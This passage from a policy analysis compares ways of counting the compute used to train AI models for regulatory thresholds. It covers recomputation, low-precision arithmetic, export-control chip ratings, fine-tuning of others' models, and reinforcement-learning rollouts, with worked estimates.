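That estimate matches the compute budget in Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The paper also gives a figure of 16.55 trillion tokens, the amount that Meta's scaling laws recommended for a slightly smaller model. This figure is easy to mistake for the amount of training data actually used, and using it would give an estimate of about 4.0 × 10²⁵ operations.

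For the main part of the run, Meta reports 16,384 H100 chips, each achieving 400 × 10¹² FLOP/s, about 41% of peak. It also reports that more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training, despite 466 interruptions during one stretch of 54 days. Those 54 days would account for

16,384 × (4.67 × 10⁶ seconds) × (400 × 10¹²) × 0.9 ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is a little under three quarters of the budget. At the same pace, the whole run would take about 75 days, or 29 million chip-hours. That is plausible, since Erben and colleagues estimate that current leading models train for two to four months. The agreement supports Meta's total but doesn't prove it, because Meta's utilisation figures are also based on a count of the operations that the model requires.

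The 90% matters because utilisation normally covers only the time when the model is training. Clusters of this size fail often, and after a failure the developer has to restart from the last saved copy of the model and repeat some of the work. Reflection calls the share of time spent on steps that survive into the finished model "goodput". For Beam's pre-training, which took 21.9 days on 6,144 chips with a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, goodput was 77%:

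6,144 × (1.89 × 10⁶ seconds) × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × 0.18 × 0.77 ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The architecture-based figure was 3.3 × 10²⁴, about 8% lower. Without the correction for goodput, the hardware-based estimate would be 4.7 × 10²⁴. The *Beam Model Technical Report* also gives a utilisation of 21% for periods when training ran steadily. Applying that to all 21.9 days would give 5.5 × 10²⁴, about 64% above the architecture-based figure. These inputs are all correct but describe different parts of the same three weeks, so a counting convention that uses the hardware formula has to specify the period that L and U cover.

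### Recomputation

Recomputation, which means recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them, can cover part or all of the forward pass. Recomputing everything in effect adds a second forward pass, which raises the total from six to eight FLOP per parameter per token. Megatron-LM, a widely used training system, had a formula for estimating training time with a factor of eight, which is consistent with this total.

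For Model M, full recomputation adds

2 × (250 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) = 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The chips then perform 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the finished model is the same as one trained with 6 × 10²⁵.

Whether a developer needs recomputation depends largely on memory. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B without it at a context of 8,192 tokens. Reflection didn't need it to pre-train Beam, but used full recomputation for reinforcement learning with long contexts.

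Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor the Commission requires developers to count recomputation. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, instead calls on developers to count all the operations they actually perform, including ones that were not needed in theory, because any exclusion lets them leave real work out of the total. One of its examples is multiplication by zero. Some training techniques cause many of these multiplications, which the chips still carry out, and the techniques often improve the model.

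That example doesn't quite fit recomputation, which leaves the model unchanged. The worry about abuse is still reasonable, since a developer could record other forward passes, such as those that generate rollouts, as recomputation. But full recomputation normally repeats each forward pass once, so it accounts for at most about a quarter of the operations in a training run, and a reviewer could question any larger claim.

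If developers count recomputation, two companies could train identical models and the one whose chips had less memory would report up to a third more compute. A model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of useful training could then pass the European threshold on one cluster and stay below it on another. For a threshold meant to track capability, excluding recomputation is the better rule. Reporting it separately, as the itemised accounts that Casper and colleagues propose would allow, would answer much of the objection to excluding it.

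The convention should also require developers to exclude recomputation. The Commission's wording makes this optional, so Model M's developer could properly declare either 6 × 10²⁵ or 8 × 10²⁵ operations. That does little harm when a regulator only wants to know whether a model exceeds 10²⁵, but it would make two countries' totals hard to compare.

Raw hardware logs include recomputation because the chips carry it out like any other calculation. Engineers therefore distinguish hardware FLOP utilisation, which covers everything the chips do, from model FLOP utilisation, which covers only the operations the model requires. Model M's 35% is model FLOP utilisation. With full recomputation, a log of the chips' activity over the same 20 days would show about 47%. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling AI infrastructure, cites a run on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips with 57.8% hardware utilisation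 and 46.2% model utilisation. An estimate based on the hardware figure would be 25% higher than one based on the model figure.

The Commission's formula includes "GPU utilisation" without specifying which kind. A developer who enters a figure from raw logs has to subtract recomputation afterwards, and the logs may not show how much there was. The developer would then need details of the model's design, which this method was supposed to make unnecessary.

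### How far the estimates differ, and how far they may

Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so some pairs were considerably further apart. They propose that developers report both estimates and that the regulator compare the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product) with the threshold. For estimates of 1.0 and 1.4, the geometric mean is about 1.18, which differs from each estimate by the same factor. The ordinary average, 1.2, is proportionally closer to the higher estimate.

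However, the study's main text specifies the geometric mean, while its annex on measurement specifies the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the estimates differ. The two means are almost equal for 1.0 and 1.4, but even a small difference can matter near a threshold. If a developer's estimates were 0.8 × 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁵, the geometric mean would be 1.02 × 10²⁵ and the harmonic mean 0.99 × 10²⁵, so the model would exceed the European threshold only with the geometric mean.

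Averaging is sensible when two estimates of the same quantity have separate errors of similar size. It is less sensible when they measure different things. For Model M with full recomputation, the architecture-based estimate is 6 × 10²⁵ and the raw hardware figure is 8 × 10²⁵. Their geometric mean, 6.9 × 10²⁵, is neither the number of operations that the training required nor the number that the chips performed. The developer should first remove known differences, such as recomputation and lost time, and explain what remains. (Regulators can also use an unexplained gap as a warning of misreporting.)

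Erben and colleagues propose an average but prefer the hardware-based method for regulation. It is simple, works for any training technique, and reveals less about the model's design and data, which companies guard more closely than their use of chips. They acknowledge that it can't separate two activities that share the same chips and doesn't cover computation on another company's machines. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, where something fails about every half hour, individual logs would be too unwieldy to submit, so they suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster.

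The architecture-based method seems better for defining the total in an international convention. A developer can apply it before training starts and use it to assign operations to each activity, which an itemised account requires. It also excludes recomputation automatically. The hardware-based estimate would then serve as a check.

The Frontier Model Forum allows a 5% margin for deliberate shortcuts, such as ignoring the step that turns tokens into numbers or the network that chooses experts. The error from 6PD slightly exceeds that limit for Llama 3.1 405B, because leaving out attention changes the total by 6 to 7%. The Commission's 30% margin covers the whole estimate, including uncertainty about utilisation and how a run will go.

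The Commission measures its margin from the reported figure, so when the two methods disagree by the average factor of 1.4, the choice of figure determines whether the margin covers both estimates. Reporting the higher estimate, 1.4, gives a range of 0.98 to 1.82, which includes the lower estimate of 1.0. Reporting 1.0 gives a range of only 0.7 to 1.3, which excludes the higher estimate. The geometric mean, 1.18, gives a range of 0.83 to 1.54, and the fact that this includes both estimates is a better argument for using it than any claim that it is more accurate.

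Erben and colleagues would also let developers leave small activities out of detailed tracking if these come to less than 20% of total training compute, though the regulator could still ask for any of them. Since the geometric mean lies about 18% from each estimate, they regard differences below roughly 20% as too small for measurement to distinguish. But an omission can only lower the total, whereas a measurement error can also raise it. If a convention granted both a 20% exemption and a 30% margin, a developer whose true total was 1.6 × 10²⁵ could leave out just under a fifth, underestimate the rest by a little under a quarter, and declare a figure below 10²⁵ without breaking the rules.

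## Whether low-precision operations count the same

The estimates so far have treated every operation alike. But Erben and colleagues note that each halving of precision, such as from 16 bits to 8, typically doubles the speed of the same hardware. A developer who makes that switch can therefore perform up to twice as many operations in the same time. A convention has to specify whether each 8-bit operation counts as a whole operation or as half of one.

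### Equal counting and weighted counting

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256, and a 4-bit number only 16. Shorter numbers need less memory and smaller circuits, so chips can process them faster. They also require coarser rounding, which could make a model worse.

Under equal counting, the rule of the European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum, every operation adds one to the total. Under weighted counting, an operation adds more or less depending on its number of bits, and the total comes out in equivalents of some reference precision. With 16 bits as the reference:

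weighted total = operations × (bits ÷ 16)

Model M's developer used 8-bit arithmetic. Equal counting gives 6 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training, and weighted counting gives half that, 3 × 10²⁵. Model M's duties are the same either way, because both totals are above the European threshold. The counting method would matter for a model with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations at 8 bits, because weighting would reduce its total to 7.5 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.

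Weighting also requires choosing a reference precision. Scientific computing traditionally uses 64-bit numbers, and Model M's total is only 7.5 × 10²⁴ in 64-bit equivalents. A threshold of 10²⁵ weighted operations could therefore include or exclude Model M depending on the reference, even though the training run is the same.

None of the AI laws in force weights training operations by their precision. California's definition doesn't mention precision, so the natural reading is that all operations count equally. The precedents for weighting come from export controls, which restrict the sale of powerful chips and computers to certain countries.

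### How export controls rate chips and computers

The United States rates AI chips by their total processing performance, or TPP. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of combined multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step counts as two operations. The controls cover chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as some slower chips with high performance for their area. A chip can reach 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. Nvidia's A100, with 312 trillion at 16 bits, has a TPP of 4,992, just above the threshold.

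The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. Multiplying each speed, in trillions, by its number of bits gives 15,824 and 15,832, which are close enough to make the formula useful for rating chips. A limit in plain operations per second would have to specify a precision, and a manufacturer could then design a chip that was slow at that precision and fast at others. TPP prevents this by using the highest value that a chip reaches at any precision.

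The near-constant value reflects how Nvidia designed the H100, and it doesn't hold for every precision or chip. At 64 bits, the H100 performs 67 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of only about 4,300. Nvidia's GB300 runs 4-bit arithmetic at about three times its 8-bit speed, so its TPP is about 50% higher at 4 bits than at 8.

Two older formulas treated short numbers quite differently. Both come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (40 of them in 2006) that coordinates export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. For more than a decade the group rated computers by composite theoretical performance. This multiplied the calculating rate of each processing unit, R, by a factor for the length of the numbers in bits, WL:

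R × (1/3 + WL/96)

The rating multiplies a chip's speed by a factor that depends on the length of the numbers it processes. The factor is 1 at 64 bits, 1/2 at 16 bits and 5/12 at 8 bits, and it never falls below 1/3. Doubling a chip's speed by going from 16 bits to 8 therefore raises its rating by two thirds.

By the early 2000s cheap processors had acquired special instructions for short numbers, mainly to handle sound and video. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that these instructions inflated the ratings, overstating the scientific ability of ordinary machines by as much as a factor of two. The formula was also hard to calculate. In December 2005 the Wassenaar states replaced it with adjusted peak performance:

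APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

Each R is the peak rate at which one processor adds and multiplies numbers of 64 bits or more. Operations on shorter numbers don't count. The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and 0.3 for other processors. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), an earlier rule with the same title as the current American one, still used this measure for whole computers, alongside TPP for chips.

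The table applies the three formulas to the H100's peak speeds, with the weight of 0.3 for adjusted peak performance.

| Precision | Peak speed, trillion operations per second | Total processing performance | Speed × old Wassenaar length factor | Adjusted peak performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 67 | 4,288 | 67 | 20 |
| 16 bits | 989 | 15,824 | 495 | 0 |
| 8 bits | 1,979 | 15,832 | 825 | 0 |

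Adjusted peak performance suited its purpose of identifying the supercomputers that mattered most for national security, because those machines worked on high-precision numbers. It would give almost no weight to the arithmetic in a modern AI training run. Any weighting reflects a judgement about which precision matters, and the judgement behind this metric became outdated in less than twenty years.

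Rating a chip also differs from counting a training run. A chip has several possible speeds depending on the precision, so a rule for rating it has to combine them or choose one. A finished run has only the operations that took place, so weighting them by precision needs a different justification, such as a link between precision and what the model can do.

### What lower precision costs in capability

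The Forum justifies counting operations equally at every precision by claiming that the number of operations is the main driver of capability, though it accepts that the work behind an operation varies with precision. Erben and colleagues similarly claim that, for the same number of operations, a model trained at 32 bits performs only marginally better than one trained at 16, but they cite no study for this. Large developers also made the choice between 32 and 16 bits years ago, and now choose between 16, 8 and 4.

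Tanishq Kumar and colleagues (2024) studied that range in *Scaling Laws for Precision*. They trained more than 465 small language models at different precisions and fitted a formula to the results. In their formula, a model trained at low precision behaves like one with fewer parameters. They found that about 7 or 8 bits gives the best model for a fixed amount of compute, assuming, as in TPP, that the compute counted for each operation is proportional to its bits. They predicted that below 4 bits, a model would need to be more than four times as large to reach the same loss.

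Those results are now mainly of historical interest, because the largest models in the study had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 26 billion tokens, and developers have since found better rounding methods. But the general pattern has held up fairly well. Reducing precision to 8 bits causes little loss, and going lower causes more problems.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes one of the first very large models trained mostly in 8 bits. DeepSeek first compared 8-bit with 16-bit training on two smaller models, using about a trillion tokens for each. The losses stayed within 0.25% of each other, which DeepSeek considered normal variation between runs.

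*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes how NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens at 4-bit precision and compared it with an 8-bit version. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher than the 8-bit model's for most of the run and about 1.5% higher by the end. To get this result, NVIDIA kept roughly 15% of the layers that do the main multiplications at 16 bits and rounded some numbers up or down at random so that the errors would tend to cancel.

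Loss falls very slowly late in training, so even a 1% gap in loss can matter. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, a model with 12 billion parameters would come within 1% of its final loss after about half of the 10 trillion tokens. By that measure, the 4-bit model could have lost the benefit of half its operations, or more by the end of the run. Its test score, however, suggests it lost almost nothing. The law comes from other models and data, so the factor of two is rough, but it is a reason to leave open whether 4-bit operations count the same.

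Developers are already training large models at low precision, though the question of how to count these operations is unsettled. In 2026 NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Super, a mixture-of-experts model with about 12 billion active parameters, which it pre-trained in its 4-bit format on 25 trillion tokens. Counting all operations equally, regardless of precision, gives about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Treating them all as 4-bit, with each counted as a quarter of a 16-bit operation, would give the equivalent of 4.5 × 10²³ 16-bit operations.

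This evidence favours counting 8-bit training operations the same as 16-bit ones. Weighting operations by bit width would halve a model's total even though the model loses almost no capability. It would also make it easy for developers to stay under a threshold. A company that planned 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations at 16 bits could switch to 8 bits, train nearly the same model and declare 9 × 10²⁴.

Counting 4-bit operations the same as higher-precision ones may overstate what they contributed. A discount could be justified, but nobody yet knows how large it should be, and better rounding methods would change its size. A formula based on the number of bits would be right only by chance, because a single factor per bit can't describe a loss that is close to zero between 16 and 8 bits and possibly substantial between 8 and 4. If the purpose is to select models for closer examination, an overstated total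 does less harm than an understated one.

The best argument for weighting operations by bit length is that the same budget buys more operations when the numbers are shorter, so smaller companies reach the threshold sooner. A weighted count would hold steady, because an hour on an H100 yields about the same weighted total at 8 bits as at 16. But regulators can deal with cheaper operations by raising the threshold, as they would if chips became cheaper for any other reason.

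Weighting operations by precision is also harder than counting them equally. A training run mixes precisions, often within a single step. In a typical 8-bit multiplication, the chip multiplies 8-bit numbers but adds up the results in a longer format. DeepSeek kept several parts of its model at higher precision, including attention and the network that chooses experts. The American export rule avoids some of the difficulty by using only the bit length of the longest input to the multiplication and ignoring the addition. Even this rule is awkward to apply to newer formats. In NVIDIA's 4-bit format, each group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, so the average is about 4.5 bits per number. A developer who counts operations equally needs none of these details, because the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token is the same at any precision.

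An itemised account can still record the main precision beside each activity. Model M's entry would then read "6 × 10²⁵, mostly 8-bit", and a government that preferred weighted totals could calculate its own.

### How precision can double a hardware-based estimate

Even if operations at every precision count equally, precision still affects the hardware-based estimate, because that estimate multiplies by the chip's peak speed, which depends on the number format. Using the wrong format's peak speed can cause a large error, for example when estimating DeepSeek-V3's training compute.

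The model has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips but the same peak speeds at 16 and 8 bits. Pre-training took about 2.66 million chip-hours, so each chip achieved on average

(3.3 × 10²⁴) ÷ (2.66 × 10⁶ × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

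That is about 35% of the 16-bit peak and 17% of the 8-bit peak. Either percentage gives the right total with its own peak.

Now suppose that an inspector has the chip-hours but no utilisation figure. The inspector knows that DeepSeek trained in 8 bits, looks up the 8-bit peak and assumes 35%, an ordinary value for a large run:

(2.66 × 10⁶ × 3,600) × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × 0.35 ≈ 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The estimate is twice the architecture-based figure, although each step looks reasonable. DeepSeek-V3 is below the European threshold by either figure, but the same mistake would put a model with a true total of 6 × 10²⁴ operations over the threshold, at 1.2 × 10²⁵.

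The assumption fails because past utilisation figures come mostly from 16-bit training. Switching to 8 bits speeds up the multiplications, but chips still wait for data from one another, and the parts of the model that stay at higher precision run no faster. Utilisation therefore tends to fall when measured against the higher 8-bit peak.

Weighted counting would solve only part of this problem. The H100 and H800 have nearly the same weighted speed at 16 and 8 bits, so the inspector could use one peak speed for both formats, but would still have to guess what fraction of it DeepSeek had achieved. The run comes to about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 16-bit equivalents, or 17% of what the chips could have done in the same time at their peak 16-bit speed. An inspector who assumed 35% would again get about twice the actual total.

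In its guidelines, the Commission asks for the "peak theoretical performance" of the chips without mentioning the number format. Its worked example for H100 chips uses the 16-bit peak without stating why. Erben and colleagues are more careful and specify the format that the developer used in each phase of the run. An international convention should do the same and require developers to state the peak speed used to calculate every utilisation figure. Model M's 35%, for example, is measured against its chips' 8-bit peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Against a 16-bit peak half as high, the same run would show a utilisation of 70%, and an inspector might well suspect an error.

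### Integer operations, zeros and near-binary networks

Some training arithmetic can use integers instead of floating-point numbers. Integers are evenly spaced, with no exponent to move the decimal point. Many AI chips can multiply them, and the H100 handles 8-bit integers at the same speed as 8-bit floating-point numbers.

The AI Act measures training compute in floating-point operations, and the Commission's instruction to count all operations equally refers only to floating-point precision. A developer who trained partly with integers could argue that those operations don't count. Large developers mostly train in floating point, so the gap matters little for now, but it is easy to close. The Forum would count any numerical operation, and California's law explicitly includes integer operations. TPP treats integers and floating-point numbers of the same length alike.

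Export controls once distinguished more sharply between integer and floating-point operations. In *Category 4*, the chapter on computers in the American control list of about 2001, an integer-only processing unit was credited with a third of its addition rate, while a floating-point unit was credited with the full rate of its faster operation. Such a discount is no longer justified for large matrix multiplications on modern chips.

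Structured sparsity raises the separate question of whether to count operations that the chip skips. In Nvidia's version, the developer sets two of every four neighbouring parameters to zero, and the chip skips the multiplications by zero. Erben and colleagues would count only operations on nonzero parameters. Casper and colleagues' rule counts every operation the chips perform, which gives the same total here and a different one only on hardware that can't skip the zeros.

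Manufacturers often quote chip speeds that include the operations skipped through sparsity, which doubles the figure. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit work, with a note that this assumes sparsity. Without sparsity the speed is 989 trillion. Anyone who overlooks the note will double the count for an ordinary training run. The American export rule uses only the speed without sparsity. A counting convention should do the same, even for sparse training, because this leaves out the operations that the chips skipped.

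The hardest case is a network whose parameters are almost single bits. In BitNet, a design from 2023, most parameters can only be +1 or −1 when the model uses them, so multiplying by one just keeps or flips a sign. Erben and colleagues suggest that this could reduce the factor in the 6PD formula from 6 to as little as 0.16. For a model of Model M's size, the difference would be enormous:

0.16 × (250 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) = 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

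This would take the model from six times the European threshold to less than a fifth of it. But the 0.16 is based on energy use, not a count of operations. For a model of a certain size, Erben and colleagues put the energy needed at 7.66 picojoules for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic and 0.20 for BitNet, then divided 6 by the ratio of the two, about 38. Using energy conflicts with their own advice to count every operation equally. In a footnote, they also describe the result as a formula for running the model, although the 6 they started from applies to training.

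Counting the operations gives a much higher factor. In the forward pass, each parameter needs an addition but no real multiplication, which is one operation instead of two. Passing the error back through the layer takes one more operation. Calculating the parameter updates still takes a multiplication and an addition, because BitNet keeps a more precise copy of each parameter during training. The total is about four FLOP per parameter per token, or 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model the size of Model M. On today's chips, which run such networks with ordinary multiplications, the total would be closer to six FLOP per parameter per token.

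A more efficient design may well save energy and money. But if it produces an equally capable model, a count that falls with energy use will miss a model the threshold was meant to identify.

### National figures and chips that are hard to compare

The computing speeds that governments publish also depend on precision. Chinese figures for the country's total computing capacity usually refer to 32-bit arithmetic, while figures for AI computing often refer to 16-bit. In 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and five other agencies set a target of more than 300 exaFLOP/s (3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s) by 2025. Reaching 300 exaFLOP/s would take about 4.5 million H100 chips at their ordinary 32-bit speed of 67 trillion operations per second, but about 300,000 at their 16-bit speed.

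An H100 can perform about 15 times as many 16-bit operations per second as 32-bit ones, because it has special circuits for shorter numbers. The difference in bits alone would suggest a factor of two. Converting a national total from one precision to another therefore requires knowing which chips it covers. Two governments that wanted to compare capacity would need a list of chips, or at least separate totals for each precision.

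The choice between equal and weighted counting would also affect countries differently, depending on their chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C, which Chinese companies use for AI, has no 8-bit floating-point mode. If one developer trained a model at 16 bits on 910Cs and another trained the same model at 8 bits on H100s, weighted counting would give the first developer twice the total of the second, while equal counting would give both the same total.

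Other new chips are difficult to rate at all. Some have particular model designs built into their circuits, and others compute inside the memory. Their makers may not mean the same thing by an operation, so their stated speeds are poor inputs for a hardware-based estimate. The architecture-based estimate avoids this problem because the number of multiplications and additions needed to train a model doesn't depend on the machine. To check a total from such chips, an inspector could time a small training job with a known number of operations on them and use the measured speed instead of the one on the data sheet.

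## Counting fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and merged models

A finished model rarely comes from a single training run. Its developer may have started from another company's model, trained it further by several methods, merged it with others and abandoned some attempts. The formulas for a single run work for each of these steps, but the rules differ on which steps count toward the finished model's total.

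### Fine-tuning another company's model

Fine-tuning consists of full passes, so it takes six FLOP per parameter per token, just as pre-training does. For the largest Llama 3 model, Erben and colleagues estimate the cost from about 9,000 training steps, assuming 16,000 examples per step and 1,000 tokens per example:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (9,000 × 16,000 × 1,000) ≈ 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about 1% of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations used in pre-training. If another company downloads the model and fine-tunes it on the same scale, the resulting model's abilities come from nearly 4 × 10²⁵ operations, of which the company performed only about 1%.

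According to the Future of Privacy Forum, California's total is cumulative, so it includes the computing power used on a model and on the earlier models it was derived from. The law's duties, however, fall on a "frontier developer". *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from the month the bill became law, defines this as someone who trains a frontier model and personally uses, or intends to use, enough computing power on it to pass the threshold. Computing power used by others therefore counts towards a model's total, but not towards whether a company is a frontier developer.

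Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. It chose a fraction because the same amount of extra training data takes more operations on a larger model, so a fixed number would result in unequal treatment of companies modifying large and small models.

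These duties cover only the modification. For example, the modifier must document the changes and the new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and manage the risks.

A modifier that doesn't know the original model's total and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it doesn't. Most original models exceed their threshold, so the substitute is usually stricter than the true figure. Modifiers therefore have a reason to ask the original developer for the total, but the developer has no similar reason to supply it.

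SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, instead set a fixed trigger of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. The fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million, according to the text in ETO AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. The trigger is close to the EU's third if the original model took 10²⁶ operations to train, but only 3% if it took 10²⁷. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, about $70 million for 10²⁶ operations, fine-tuning at the trigger would have cost about $21 million, so the cost condition would have made a difference only after prices had halved.

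In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper and colleagues propose that developers leave out the compute used to make other developers' open models. Records of how these models were built are often patchy, and anyone can obtain their abilities without effort, so the compute behind them is a poor measure of what the new developer has added. A developer would still have to count the compute behind its own recent releases, for example those from the six months before the project began. Otherwise it could pre-train a model, publish it and leave the pre-training out of its count. Companies that formally work together would count as one developer, so partners couldn't divide a run between them by publishing a half-trained model. A company could still wait out the six months, but its competitors could use the model in the meantime.

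These rules diverge when, for example, Company A trains an open model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and Company B, which has no connection to A, fine-tunes it with another 3 × 10²⁵.

| Rule | Operations that matter for B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ for the model, 3 × 10²⁵ for B itself | A frontier model, but B is not a frontier developer |
| EU, one-third rule | 3 × 10²⁵, against a third of A's total (2.7 × 10²⁵) | B takes on duties for a model with systemic risk |
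| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10²⁵ | The fine-tuning trigger doesn't apply, because A's model was below 10²⁶ |
| Exemption for open models | 3 × 10²⁵ | Above a threshold of 10²⁵, below one of 10²⁶ |

In California, A isn't a frontier developer either, since it used only 8 × 10²⁵ operations. On this reading, the state has a frontier model, but nobody has a frontier developer's duties for it. The EU's rule can produce the same gap. If the original model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations and another company adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total passes 10²⁵, but the addition is less than a third of the original. If four companies in succession each added 30% to the operations of the model they received, the last model would have nearly 2.9 times the operations of the first, though no company would have added as much as a third.

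The one-third rule also rests on the assumption that smaller modifications seldom change a model much, and the evidence from reasoning models is against this. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek's R1-Zero rose from 10% to 71% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after reinforcement learning that took a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model. If another company had done that training, that company would have stayed below the trigger. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters that improved from 45% to 68% on a standard mathematics test after fine-tuning with about 2% of its original compute.

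The guidelines allow for such cases in principle, because the one-third threshold is only an indication and the underlying test is whether the change is significant. The European Commission is less flexible in its online answers to common questions, where it says that modifiers take on duties only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed a third. A high threshold limits the burden on the many small companies that adapt existing models, and that is its justification, since a third is a poor guide to how much a model has changed.

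A counting convention has to list the operations inherited from the original model on a separate line, with that model's name and the source of the figure. It doesn't have to decide who carries the duties, because California could add that line to the total, the Commission could calculate one third of it, and a government that preferred the exemption could leave it out.

Sometimes it isn't clear who modified a model. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface without handing over its parameters. The Commission would judge these cases individually, and control over the parameters may be an important factor.

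The Commission treats everything a developer does after pre-training as work on the same model, which causes a problem when a developer makes several variants. Suppose a base model took 8 × 10²⁴ operations and its developer uses another 10²⁴ on each of five separate variants. Each variant took 9 × 10²⁴ operations, including the base model's training, but the total for all five is 1.3 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold. It makes more sense to count only the base model's training and the variant's own, since no variant benefits from the training of the other four.

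### Rollouts

In reinforcement learning, each token costs two FLOP per active parameter when the model generates it in a rollout, and six more when the developer trains the model on it. Model M generates 10 trillion tokens of rollouts, and its developer trains it on all of them:

Generation: 2 × (250 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training: 6 × (250 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Together these come to a third of the pre-training total. Leaving out generation would miss a quarter of the reinforcement learning compute, and more if the developer discards rollouts. If the developer kept only the best tenth for training, the training passes would fall to 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations while generation stayed at 5 × 10²⁴, more than three quarters of the sum.

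Generating text one token at a time also tends to use chips less efficiently than training, so a hardware-based estimate needs a separate utilisation figure for each activity.

Erben and colleagues propose two questions for deciding whether to count a computation:

1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs for training that depend on the model's current state?

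Operations count if the answer to either question is yes. For generating rollouts, the answer to the first is no, because it doesn't update any parameters. The answer to the second is yes, because the rollouts come from the model as it is at that point in training and show what it currently gets right and wrong. The operations used to generate them therefore count.

Their test case is AlphaGo Zero, which used about 540 times as many operations to generate a move as to train on it. To choose a move, the program searched through possible continuations of the game, guided by its own neural network, and the improved choice became a training example. The search didn't change the network, but the positions it produced reflected how the network played at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different one. The answer to the second question is therefore yes, and the search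 counts toward training compute.

The two questions work less well when rollouts have a second use. A developer might have a model answer a million questions, then fine-tune it on the correct answers. The answers depend on the model's current state, which is a reason to count the compute used to generate them. But they could also help train other models, which Erben and colleagues give as a reason to leave that compute out. A developer could therefore save its rollouts as a data set and claim the exclusion.

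The Commission largely avoids this difficulty for the 10²⁵ threshold. Its annex doesn't mention rollouts, but they fit its rule on synthetic data, which counts the forward passes used to generate any data that the public can't access. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. This rule is better for rollouts because a developer can more easily establish who can access the data than how far the data depended on the model.

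The Commission counts compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" toward its 10²³ indicator. Erben and colleagues use nearly the same words for a category that includes rollouts, but the Commission doesn't adopt their two questions. A developer could reasonably read the Commission's phrase as either including or excluding rollouts.

### Models that help with the training

Reinforcement learning often relies on a separate reward model to score the rollouts. The Commission lets developers exclude the compute used to train it. Erben and colleagues would also exclude that compute, but would count the forward passes that a finished reward model makes during the main model's training. They would count the training of both models only if each depended on the other, as when one network learns to produce fake images while another learns to detect them.

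Epoch AI objects to leaving reward models out of the count. A company may generate millions of answers to train a reward model, and the quality of its scores largely determines what the main model learns. But a company can use one reward model for several main models, and there is no obvious rule for dividing its training compute between them. Reporting that compute on a separate line, with a note of the other models that used the reward model, would inform regulators without the need to divide it.

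Some of these distinctions hardly affect the total. Erben and colleagues use the example of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. During training, the developer compares the probabilities the model gives each answer with those from a frozen copy of its starting version. Erben and colleagues would not count the work of producing the answers and their grades, because other projects could reuse them. The frozen copy's forward passes do count, because its probabilities are useful only for this model, and they add two FLOP per parameter per token to the usual six.

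For Tülu 405B, a model that AllenAI trained in this way on about 150 million tokens, the result is

8 × (405 × 10⁹) × (150 × 10⁶) ≈ 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

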